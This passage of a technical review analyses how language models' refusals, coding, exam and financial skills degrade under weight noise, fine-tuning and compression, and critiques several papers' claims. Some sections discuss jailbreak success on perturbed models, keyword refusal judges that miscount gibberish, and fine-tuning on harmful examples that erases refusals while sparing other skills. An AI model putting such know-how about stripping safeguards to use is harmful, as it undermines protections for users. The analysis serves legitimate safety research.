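| 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

With equal margins, the loss more than quadruples before success falls by three points. With mixed margins, success has almost no plateau because the items with small margins start to fail immediately. Success on the written answers holds steady and then collapses, although each token's margin behaves exactly as in the first benchmark. It falls to zero because many tokens must all stay correct, whereas success on a two-way choice under this kind of noise never falls below the 50% guessing rate.

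Differences in margins could therefore explain why Peng and colleagues found a basin for refusals and a slope for exam questions. Safety training teaches a model to respond similarly to many harmful requests, so the margins in favour of refusing may be large and similar. Exam questions range from easy to nearly impossible, so their margins may vary more. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure margins, but their jailbreak experiment fits it. Jailbreaks are prompts written or optimized to get past a model's refusals, and one that barely works should fail after a slight change to the weights. Jailbreaks did work significantly less often on slightly perturbed copies of the models than on the originals. For LLaMA2, however, the test used only six prompts, four of which worked on the original.

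The model can also be compared with Qwen's coding scores. For an answer with $n$ decisive tokens, all with the same margin, it gives

$$S(\alpha) = 0.88 \times \Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\alpha}\right)^{n}$$

Here $k$ is the size of step at which the noise equals the margin. Setting $k = 0.0123$ and $n = 162$ gives these values:

| Step | Measured coding score | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
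| 0.004 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 0.03 |

The two constants could be adjusted to fit the middle two rows, so agreement there is not evidence for the model. The last row is a small test, and the model's prediction is close, though the actual collapse is slightly sharper. The value of $n$ is also plausible for a short program. The model still predicts a score of 0.88 at a step of 0.003, so it produces both a plateau and a steep drop without any abrupt change in the margins.

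Several things could make the real collapse sharper. Noise in early layers passes through all the later ones, so the shift in the margins may grow faster than the step. Noise may also lower the margins of correct tokens more often than it raises them. And once a model writes a wrong token, it has to continue from it.

All items also share the same noise, so their margins may rise or fall together. A curve drawn along one direction can then change more abruptly than an average over many directions, and the change can come at a different distance on each side of the original weights. Sample replies from Peng and colleagues' LLaMA2 model suggest such a difference. At $\alpha = -0.25$, the model correctly added up a startup's spending but also began a tutorial on creating viruses. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it refused to help with the viruses but failed to finish the sum. These are single replies, but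 they show that distance from the original weights doesn't determine which behaviour fails.

### Different wording, same answer

Chen and colleagues show that the copies inside a basin word their text differently but still answer correctly. They take this as a sign that the copies share an ability and not merely a fixed output. They use this finding to answer the suspicion that basins come from thresholding. If noise left every token choice unchanged, they argue, the copies would write identical text.

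The evidence is thin, consisting of one prompt answered by the original model and nine noisy copies. The noise scale was 0.01, although Qwen's coding score had already reached zero at 0.006. Other parts of the paper use scales of 0.003 and 0.01 to 0.03. The prompt may be easier than the coding problems, or the scales may not be comparable. Either way, the example can't establish what happens within the basin defined by the coding scores.

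A larger set of such examples would still rule out only the simplest version of the objection. A benchmark applies a second threshold when it marks the finished answer, and many different texts pass. Ruan and colleagues found that most tokens in a mathematical solution can change without making the final answer wrong. A noisy model can therefore change its wording at many unimportant positions while the margins at the decisive ones shrink steadily. To check whether this happens, researchers would have to measure the margins at decisive tokens for many problems, at several steps inside the basin.

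Basins are still real under the threshold account. If a model keeps solving the same problems at a step of 0.0015, it has kept its practical ability, even if its probabilities have changed. But a flat success curve is not enough to conclude that the weights lie in a region where little changes.

### What a judge records when the output is nonsense

At $\alpha = -0.5$, Peng and colleagues' LLaMA2 model answered the request for a virus tutorial with "group, and the un-verification of the system" and more text like it. The reply contains no refusal phrase, so it counts as a successful attack under the keyword rule, although nobody could use it to make a virus. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the reply was a string of stray words and colons. Some of the models counted as "unsafe" at the outer ends of the plot can therefore no longer write a sentence.

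This doesn't fully explain the lost refusals. The tutorial at $\alpha = -0.25$ was fluent, and the model's perplexity on 80 prompts from MT-Bench stayed low until $\alpha$ passed 0.4 in either direction. However, perplexity is a poor scale for judging when the damage starts, because it is the exponential of the loss. If the loss follows the rounded bowl described earlier and rises from 2 nats at the centre to 3.5 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 8 at $\alpha = 0.5$, the perplexity rises from 7 to 33 to 2,981. On a plot tall enough to show the last value, the first two look almost the same.

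Nonsense output is scored differently on other benchmarks. A program made of stray words fails its tests, so a coding score falls to zero. A four-option exam scored by comparing the options always yields a choice, so a ruined model still gets about 25%. These scoring rules exaggerate the contrast between safety and exam knowledge. Under the keyword rule, a broken model drops from nearly perfect safety to the worst possible score, while a model that started at 30% on abstract algebra can fall only about five points.

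Keyword rules can also count a reply as a refusal when the model hasn't refused. Peng and colleagues gave the base version of LLaMA2, which has no safety training, the chat model's prompt format. The model sometimes repeated the safety instructions at the start of the prompt, and the detector counted those replies as refusals because the instructions contained refusal phrases. Reading a sample of the replies at each step would catch both errors, and so would adding a third category for unintelligible text.

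### Loss and accuracy under the same noise

Noisy weights are a practical concern for engineers who build analog chips, which save energy by multiplying numbers inside the memory that stores them but reproduce each weight only approximately. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, measured the errors of such a chip and built a noise model to match. They then ran language models with a cluster of 16 chips doing most of the multiplications and ordinary processors doing the rest. The noise level was 0.15, meaning a typical error was about 15% of the weight's size.

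| Model | Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million weights | loss (nats) | 3.412 | 3.451 |
| 125 million weights | loss (nats) | 3.183 | 3.207 |
| Llama-3-8B | accuracy on GSM8K | 74.8% | 51.2% |

The loss of the 125-million-weight model rose by 0.75%, while Llama's accuracy fell by 31.6%. These percentages are not quite comparable, because they come from different models and because a percentage of loss has little meaning when no model could bring its loss on ordinary text to zero. The rise of 0.024 nats per token is more informative. If a sampled answer depended on 16 tokens and the loss on each rose by 0.024 nats, its chance of being right would fall by about 32%, which matches the fall in Llama's accuracy. The two results are therefore compatible, despite the large difference between the percentages.

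Feng and colleagues also estimated how much noise each model could take before its score worsened by 2%. The limit was 0.19 for the 45-million-weight model and 0.28 for the 125-million-weight one, in line with the finding that larger models tolerate more noise. For Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, it was only 0.03. The table lists accuracy for Llama and loss for the small models, so the 2% presumably refers to accuracy for Llama, and its low limit probably has more to do with the measure than with the model. These figures therefore don't establish that Llama is nine times as fragile as the 125-million-weight model. Separating the effect of the measure from that of the model would require both loss and accuracy from the same noisy copies of one model, which the study doesn't report.

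Feng and colleagues ran simulations in which they raised the noise to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, comparing two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. A diffusion model starts from a masked text and fills it in over many rounds, so it can choose high-confidence words first and leave uncertain ones for later. The ordinary models were more accurate without noise but no longer led at 0.1. At 0.3 the diffusion models were ahead on all eight benchmarks, by 20 points on ARC Challenge and by 45 on GSM8K. The larger gap on GSM8K is consistent with errors building up in long written solutions, though the guessing rate also limits how far the ordinary models' scores can fall on ARC Challenge.

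The researchers tested whether early mistakes spread by forcing small diffusion models to settle a token either in the first round or eight rounds later, with the same prompt, noise and number of rounds. In the 45-million-weight model, waiting reduced the mismatch in the text that followed from 0.835 to 0.265. Averaging out the noise isn't enough to explain why repeated rounds help, because drawing fresh noise in each round gave no systematic advantage over keeping the same noise throughout. The noise lowered the correct token's average margin by at most 0.541 nats, much less than the margin gained from seeing more of the correct surrounding text. An error in that surrounding text can therefore do more harm than the noise does directly, and teacher forcing hides this harm.

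The number of rounds also changed how much accuracy LLaDA lost to noise. At a noise level of 0.15, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38.1% to 22.7% with 64 rounds, but only from 74.1% to 71.2% with 512. Prompts can have a similar effect. Peng and colleagues measured safety around a model's weights by averaging 100 minus the attack success rate over noisy copies of the model. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scored 74.11 with its usual system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 20.78 without it. The width of a basin therefore depends on both the model's weights and how people run it.

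## Moving the weights in the direction of fine-tuning

Random noise moves a model's weights in no particular direction, while fine-tuning moves them in whatever direction lowers the loss on the new data. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning should do less harm than noise because, unlike noise, it is meant to improve the model. If so, a model's tolerance of noise would limit how much fine-tuning could make it forget. Their own measurements contradict this when fine-tuning and noise move the weights the same distance. Still, models that tolerate noise better often forget less, so noise tolerance helps somewhat to predict forgetting.

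### Why noise misses the harmful directions

Suppose noise adds a random number of typical size $\sigma$ to each of $d$ weights. This moves the weights a total distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but only about $\sigma$ along any direction picked in advance. With seven billion weights and $\sigma = 0.003$, the total distance is about 251 and the distance along the chosen direction is about 0.003. A fine-tuning run that ends 3 units from its starting point has moved the weights about a thousand times as far in its own direction as the noise does.

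The shape of the loss surface makes this matter. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in loss after a small move $\Delta$ from a well-trained model as

$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa(\Delta)$$

where $\kappa(\Delta)$ is the curvature of the surface in the direction of the move. For random noise, $\kappa$ is close to the average over all directions. Suppose one direction out of seven billion is a million times as curved as the average. It accounts for only 0.014% of the damage from noise, but a move straight along it does a million times as much damage as noise of the same length.

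Sampling more random directions doesn't solve the problem, because an optimizer doesn't move the weights in a random direction. Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusals intact at a noise scale of 0.01, which is good evidence about the effect of noise.

### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

To find the worst direction, Chen and colleagues started with a perturbation of the same length as the noise and repeatedly adjusted it to make the model worse, keeping its length fixed. They presumably used a smooth substitute for task success, such as the loss, because a score of 0 or 1 has no gradient to follow. They tried this on a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model, and every capability had already collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

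The paper also tests moving the original Qwen2.5-7B along a straight line towards each of three fine-tuned versions. In the direction of Qwen's official long-context version, refusals held up about as well as under random noise. In the direction of a model trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the flat region was narrower and its edges steeper. In the direction of a model trained on harmful examples, refusals failed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. The paper's description of harmful fine-tuning as moving in nearly the worst direction therefore fits only the refusals, since the true worst direction ruined those other abilities too.

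A further comparison used two sets of programming examples, one with hidden security flaws and one with safe code. Refusals had a much narrower basin in the direction of fine-tuning on the flawed code than in the direction of fine-tuning on the safe code, but MMLU scores had similarly wide basins in both. How far the weights can move before the model loses a capability therefore depends on the capability as well as the direction.

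These curves extend well beyond the fine-tuned models. A step of 0.0005, the smallest in the paper's list of scores under noise, puts a seven-billion-weight model 42 units from the original, but one of the Alpaca runs ended only 3.14 units away. Most of such a curve shows what would happen if someone kept moving the weights in a straight line, which is little help in judging the damage at the point where training stopped.

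### A guarantee that covers every direction

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage from any fine-tuning, using a technique called randomized smoothing that other researchers developed to protect classifiers against manipulated inputs. The technique replaces the model's own success $S(\theta)$ with the average success of many noisy copies:

$$\bar S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[S(\theta + \epsilon)\right], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

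If fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, then

$$\left|\bar S(\theta_1) - \bar S(\theta_0)\right| \leq \frac{\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_0\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Averaging the score over noisy copies of a model gives it a usable slope. For example, if a model has one weight $w$ and answers correctly only when $w$ is below 1, its score is flat except for a vertical drop at 1, where the slope is infinite. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the weight, the share of correct copies is $\Phi((1-w)/\sigma)$, which falls gradually as $w$ increases. This curve is steepest at $w = 1$, where the magnitude of its slope is the peak height of the noise's bell curve, $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$.

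The same reasoning works with billions of weights. The noisy copies of the original model form one cloud of points, and those of the fine-tuned model form another. If the centres are close together compared with $\sigma$, the clouds mostly overlap. The average of a score between 0 and 1 can differ between the clouds by at most their total variation distance, which is at most the right-hand side of the inequality. This limit doesn't depend on how the network works, so it holds even in the worst direction. It doesn't apply to loss, which has no upper bound.

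A stronger version also uses the starting score:

$$\bar S(\theta_1) \geq \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\bar S(\theta_0)\right) - \frac{\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_0\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use $\sigma = 0.003$ and a refusal rate of at least 90% among the noisy copies. Putting those values into the two formulas gives the following guarantees:

| Distance moved | Guaranteed refusal rate, simple bound | Guaranteed refusal rate, stronger bound |
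|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 77% | 83% |
| 0.003 | 50% | 61% |
| 0.005 | 24% | 35% |
| 0.01 | none | 2% |

The paper puts the radius of the guaranteed region at about 0.01, but the guarantee has almost disappeared at that distance. Changing every weight by 0.00000012 moves the model that far. The guarantee covers only noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, so anyone relying on it would have to add noise to the model before using it.

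The guaranteed radius grows in proportion to $\sigma$. Extending it from 0.01 to 3.14, the distance the weights moved in the Alpaca run, would require a noise scale of about 0.94, more than 150 times the scale that reduced Qwen's coding score to zero.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model

Chen and colleagues measured the distances between several pairs of models with about seven billion weights. They compared these distances with a basin radius of 251, which is the length of a noise vector with a scale of 0.003 per weight.

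| From | To | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | after training on harmful examples | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | after Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | after Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | its base version | 25.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | official long-context version | 152.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model | 358.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 |

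All of these distances exceed the guaranteed radius. The paper states that common fine-tuning always stays inside the basin, but the distances in the last two rows extend beyond it. It presents the last row as a contrast, on the grounds that the general and mathematical models were pretrained separately. That reason doesn't apply to the DeepSeek model, which was fine-tuned from the mathematical model and lies 1.4 times the basin radius away from it. The DeepSeek model is a working reasoning model, so a model can evidently move beyond the basin radius without collapsing.

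Staying inside the radius does not guarantee safety either. The run on harmful examples covered less than a three-thousandth of the radius, and this kind of training made refusals fail. Even for random noise, 251 is too large for some skills, because Qwen's coding score had already dropped from 0.88 to 0.80 at that distance. Noise spreads that distance over seven billion directions, so the comparison does not show that moving the same distance in any one of them is safe.

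The table also lists no test scores, so it can't show whether the models that moved further forgot more.

### Training a model on noisy weights

If tolerance of noise protects against forgetting, training a model to tolerate noise should reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model of GPT-2's size. At each step of pretraining, they added fresh noise with a scale of 0.01 to the weights, computed the gradient of the loss at the noisy weights, and used it to update the weights without the noise. They trained a second model in the usual way with AdamW, a standard optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights). They then fine-tuned both models on Alpaca with an ordinary optimizer.

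| Measure | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Noise-trained, before | Noise-trained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text (nats) | 2.94 | 3.49 | 2.97 | 3.37 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 38.3 | 94.1 | 40.8 | 80.1 |
| LAMBADA accuracy (%) | 32.4 | 26.8 | 32.9 | 28.3 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 40.2 | 39.8 | 38.0 | 37.8 |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 44.1 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 18.2 | 23.6 | 18.9 | 21.8 |
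| WinoGrande (%) | 50.9 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 51.1 |

Noise training reduced the rise in web-text loss from 0.55 to 0.40 nats but had much less effect on task success. LAMBADA accuracy fell by 4.6 points instead of 5.6, a difference that could be due to chance, and HellaSwag scores hardly changed in either model. The main evidence for the method is therefore the smaller rise in loss, although the paper defines basins by task success. The experiment shows that noise training flattens the likelihood surface around a small model, but not whether it widens a basin in the success surface.

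Several of these benchmarks could not have detected forgetting. On ARC-Challenge, which has mostly four-option questions, the ordinary model started at 18.2%, below the guessing rate, so it had no measurable ability to lose. Its rise to 23.6% brought it closer to the guessing rate and need not mean that it learned any science. The benchmark's creators selected questions that simple word-matching methods got wrong, so a weak model that relies on word associations can score below chance, and its score can rise when fine-tuning disrupts those associations. WinoGrande questions have two options, and both models scored close to the 50% guessing rate throughout. HellaSwag and ARC-Easy scores were well above 25%, so their stability is evidence against forgetting. LAMBADA requires an exact word, which a model is very unlikely to guess, and its scores showed the clearest fall.

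### Noise and fine-tuning at known distances

A second experiment tests the link between noise and forgetting more directly. Chen and colleagues pretrained small models with six settings and recorded their loss on web text after moving the weights set distances. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a model to keep its loss low even after a small weight change in a direction that raises it. Continuous dropout multiplies the network's internal activity by random noise. The noise in the table has a scale of 0.02 and moves the weights of these models 225 units, while both fine-tuning distances are 2.25 units.

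| Pretraining method | Loss at the start | After noise | After fine-tuning on mathematics | After fine-tuning on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.68 | 5.99 | 7.00 |
| SAM, weak | 3.07 | 3.47 | 6.85 | 7.25 |
| SAM, strong | 3.08 | 3.32 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Dropout, weak | 3.06 | 3.25 | 9.04 | 9.71 |
| Dropout, strong | 3.23 | 3.30 | 5.21 | 6.32 |
| Weight noise | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.56 | 3.71 |

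With AdamW, fine-tuning on mathematics raised the loss more than four times as much as noise did, while moving the weights a hundredth as far. So the damage from noise is not an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning that moves the weights the same distance.

In the table, models that tolerated noise better did not always forget less, although the paper claims a strict correspondence between the two. The model with weak dropout tolerated noise much better than the AdamW model but forgot far more after both kinds of fine-tuning. It also forgot more after training on C4, another collection of web text. Weight noise and strong SAM did well throughout, so there is some connection, but six models are too few to measure it.

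Moving every model the same distance may not give the fairest comparison, because one model may learn the new task after a short move while another needs a long one. Users care about how much a model has forgotten by the time it has learned the task.

### When noise tolerance does predict forgetting

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then either added noise of a fixed size to the weights or fine-tuned the models with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Both kinds of change raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer. The use of perplexity can't explain this result. Longer pretraining lowers the starting perplexity, so the same rise in loss, in nats, produces a smaller rise in perplexity.

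They chose perplexity because it is smoother and less noisy than accuracy, especially for small models. They also saw a similar effect in benchmark scores for OLMo-1B. After fine-tuning on the same dialogue data, a version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. A seven-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

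Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend in their GPT-2 experiment, where the basin widened as pretraining went on. The learning rate at the end of training may explain part of the conflict. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for each small model, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the growing fragility to such reductions, which let a model settle in more sharply curved regions of the loss surface.

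Watts and colleagues changed the curvature deliberately. They pretrained models with 60 million weights using either SAM or AdamW, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on code. Web-text loss rose by about 0.1 nats in the SAM model and 0.5 in the AdamW model. The SAM models also withstood noise and 4-bit rounding better. The researchers measured less curvature along the fine-tuning direction itself in the SAM models, which supports the explanation, although the curvature formula usually overestimated the damage.

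The same study has some evidence from task success. The researchers continued training OLMo-2-1B on 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the usual method. The SAM version lost 31% less of its average benchmark score than the other version after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less after 4-bit rounding. It had no advantage after fine-tuning on music data.

A lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee less forgetting. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer, in nearly 600 pretraining runs. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models had a better tradeoff after fine-tuning between loss on the new task and loss on the old text. For models with 600 million weights fine-tuned on mathematics, this reversal occurred at only 10 tokens of pretraining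 data per weight.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal with a ratio

$$\rho = \frac{z_y - \bar z}{s}$$

where $z_y$ is the right token's logit, and $\bar z$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the wrong tokens' logits. Muon models had the higher ratio with little pretraining data and AdamW models with a lot, and a higher ratio went with better tolerance of noise. The ratio is a poor guide to greedy choices, however, because those depend on the strongest rival. If $\rho = 5$ and the noise in each logit is as large as $s$, the paper's formula guarantees that on average 89% of the wrong tokens stay below the right one. In a vocabulary of 50,000, that still allows more than 5,000 to overtake it.

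The starting model is only part of the explanation. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each, using different learning rates. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates scored worse on six tests of general ability. Each set of runs began from the same model, so that model's tolerance of noise can't account for the difference. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) bound the forgetting at each step by the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss, instead of by the total distance the weights move. Their method takes smaller steps when the loss is high, and it reduced forgetting by 93% on average with no loss of performance on the new tasks.

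### A cliff between learning and forgetting

*Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning* (ICML 2026) reports two patterns across models and training methods. In some cases, a model gradually forgets more as it learns more of the new task. In others, a change in the training settings abruptly takes the model from learning without forgetting to catastrophic forgetting, with no further gain on the new task. Established methods for preventing forgetting do little in the second case.

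A closely related paper, *SIB*, describes the second pattern more mildly, as fine-tuning that already doesn't forget. The two descriptions are compatible if *SIB* covers only settings before the cliff and the other paper includes settings beyond it. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found something similar when varying the learning rate. Among rates that scored within three points of the best on a new task, the loss of older skills varied sharply and could exceed 12 points. Someone who chose a rate by the new task's score alone could easily pick one that causes a large loss.

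Both ICML papers propose rescaling the weights before fine-tuning to flatten the loss surface around them without changing the model's outputs. This helps when the trade-off is gradual.

Forgetting can jump between two similar training settings even if it increases gradually as the weights move. A slightly higher learning rate can send training in a different direction, so the two settings may produce weights that are far apart. If the researchers measure forgetting by task success, a smooth fall in the margins could also look like a jump in forgetting. Measuring loss on the older material in the same runs would help tell these cases apart.

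## Compression: which skills go first and what average loss leaves out

Most pruning and quantization methods use a small sample of text, called calibration text, to decide which weights to set to zero or how to round them. Engineers often check the result by measuring perplexity on general text, which requires no answer key. This check usually reveals heavy damage, but it does not reliably show which skills have suffered.

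### Perplexity on general text

*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* compared perplexity with accuracy on four benchmarks besides HellaSwag and BoolQ, using Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that had undergone low-rank compression. This method replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thinner ones.

| Benchmark | What the model chooses between | Correlation of perplexity with accuracy |
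|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | four endings to a scene | 0.77 |
| PIQA | two ways to do an everyday task | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | answers to easier science questions | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | answers to harder science questions | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | two ways to fill a gap in a sentence | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | yes and no | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.77 accounts for 59% of the variation in accuracy, and one of 0.20 for only 4%.

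The paper attributes the differences partly to how much text each score covers. On HellaSwag, the score for each ending adds up the log-probabilities of many ordinary words, much as perplexity does. On BoolQ, the score depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of two single words, which can move either way when the loss on Wikipedia text rises. WinoGrande's creators removed items that word statistics alone could solve, so predicting fluent text helps a model less there. On ARC-Challenge, right and wrong answers can be equally fluent.

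This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of six benchmarks that differ in many ways. Filtering alone can't explain WinoGrande's result, because HellaSwag was also filtered to remove wrong endings that were easy to spot, and it has the highest correlation. A better test would score the same questions in two ways.

Ye and colleagues applied GPTQ, AWQ and four other compression methods to Llama-3.1-8B and tested the compressed models on financial tasks. The classification tasks include judging the sentiment of a news sentence. Most of the numerical questions require calculations from company reports.

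| Method | Perplexity | Fall in classification (points) | Fall in numerical questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Plain rounding, 4 bits | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks the methods correctly for classification. For numerical questions, it ranks GPTQ second instead of fourth but keeps the other five in the right order relative to one another, and the rank correlation is still 0.83. Perplexity therefore separates pruning from quantization easily and makes mistakes only among the 4-bit methods, but engineers are most likely to need help choosing between methods this similar.

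GPTQ's good perplexity may come from its calibration text. While rounding the weights, GPTQ adjusts them to limit the error on that text. Ye and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity on other articles from the same collection, which probably favours GPTQ. They suggest that GPTQ's adjustment protects general language understanding better than multi-step calculation. When they calibrated GPTQ on examples of financial tasks instead, its score on numerical questions rose by 3.0 points. AWQ, which uses the calibration text only to set scaling factors, lost 1.0 point after the same switch. This supports their explanation, although the new examples differed from the Wikipedia articles in both subject and format.

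A single perplexity value also can't describe uneven damage. SparseGPT lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 3.5 points on classification and 21.5 on numerical questions. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites a more extreme case from LLM-KICK, the benchmark that *Compressing LLMs* introduced. Removing 25 to 30% of the weights significantly lowered scores on tasks that depend on factual knowledge, while perplexity hardly rose. Models pruned in a fixed pattern, such as two of every four weights, lost more than 97% of their accuracy on a set of factual questions, though their perplexities still looked reasonable. *FN-Prune* (2026) similarly found that pruned models could have better perplexity than other compressed models while the abilities they kept varied from task to task.

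Even when perplexity ranks damaged models well, it may not indicate how much they have lost. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small models could still define rare words after quantization. Across nine models at 2 bits, the rise in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the loss of definitions. But the paper reports a twelvefold difference in lost definitions at about the same rise in perplexity. The high correlation therefore doesn't establish a threshold rise in perplexity at which definitions disappear.

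Wang and Bagci had the same problem when they tried to convert a rise in loss into a fall in accuracy. They fitted the conversion on seven models and tested it on an eighth, holding out each model in turn. The predictions had an $R^2$ of −0.88, so they were considerably worse than predicting the average fall every time. Predictions from KL divergence were better, with an $R^2$ of −0.15, but still worse than predicting the average. The same rise in loss may therefore mean serious damage in one model and almost none in another.

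### Loss on reference solutions

Loss on reference answers, which Cheng and colleagues call capability loss, can reveal damage to individual skills. They used 64 items each for mathematics, code and questions that require combining facts from several articles, and compared each compressed model only with its own original. The next table shows the change in loss, in nats per token, after they removed the 30% of weights closest to zero.

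| Model | Mathematics | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.83 | +1.47 | +0.24 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +4.04 | +4.69 | +3.59 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.68 | +0.77 | +2.89 |
| OLMo-3-32B | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

A single loss on general text would not show these differences. Question answering was the least damaged skill in Qwen3-4B and the most damaged in Gemma-4-31B, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that compression damages skills in no fixed order. Size gave little protection, since the 27-billion-weight Gemma lost far more than the 4-billion-weight one.

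Loss on these solutions can also stay flat and then rise steeply. In Qwen3-4B, loss on mathematics was 0.15 nats above the original with 40% of the weights removed, 1.31 above at 50%, 5.00 at 60% and 12.34 at 70%. In a set of smaller models, the rise in loss on mathematics grew with roughly the 3.75th power of the share removed, so removing twice as many weights added about 13 times as much loss. Rounding raised the loss even more abruptly. At 6 bits, the loss stayed within 0.01 nats of the original, but at 3 bits it rose by about 6 nats or more on every skill in 12 of 14 models. Right-or-wrong scoring is therefore not always the cause when task success collapses suddenly after compression.

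The main weakness of loss as a measure is that it can improve while the model's answers get worse. Cheng and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B on 384 new questions before and after rounding it to 4 bits. Loss on the reference answers fell from 6.20 to 5.90 nats, but the share of the model's answers that matched exactly fell from 27.6% to 8.6%. When they allowed longer replies and used a more forgiving rule to extract the answer, the share still fell, from 23.4% to 8.1%.

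A loss of 6.20 nats corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.20%, and one of 5.90 nats to 0.27%. The reference wording was thus very improbable in both models, and making it slightly less so didn't help the rounded model to write a correct answer. More generally, if compression shifts the logits by small amounts $\Delta z$, the loss on a reference token $y$ changes by

$$\Delta L \approx \left(\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta z] - \Delta z_y\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

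where $p$ is the original model's distribution. The second term is approximately the KL divergence and can only raise the loss. The first term lowers the loss if the reference token's logit rises by more than the average. A reference token whose probability goes from 0.002 to 0.004 lowers the loss at that position by 0.69 nats, but a rival with a probability of 0.5 still wins under greedy decoding. In the smaller models for which Cheng and colleagues checked this formula, the first term accounted for all 17 cases in which compression lowered the loss.

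Loss on reference answers also gives almost no information about whether a model will stop at the end of its answer. The same researchers trained a small Gemma model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. The training answers had no end marker, and the small model ran on to the 96-token limit for 99% of the questions. Retraining with an end marker fixed this and raised exact matches from 0 to 12% with replies capped at 32 tokens, but the loss changed by only 0.008 nats.

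Despite these failures, loss on reference solutions follows task success when damage varies widely. Cheng and colleagues compared it with four task scores in seven pruned models, and the results were compatible with the same S-shaped curve for every model family. The measure is also partly specific to a skill. The rise in loss on one set of mathematics problems predicted the rise on a different set better than the rise on code or question answering did. The result was similar for question answering, but for code, loss on another skill was at least as good a predictor.

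### Seven kinds of damage and one order of failure

Wang and Bagci used task success to study whether the order in which skills fail depends on the kind of damage. They tested eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and damaged them in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ.

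The 16 tasks included adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word, finding a code in a list, and ten public benchmarks. Each task had 300 questions in four formats. The model chose among listed answers, wrote the answer alone, wrote it inside a JSON object (a small labelled data structure), or wrote it twice, separated by a comma. Wang and Bagci recorded most of their predictions, with thresholds for success, before they ran the tests.

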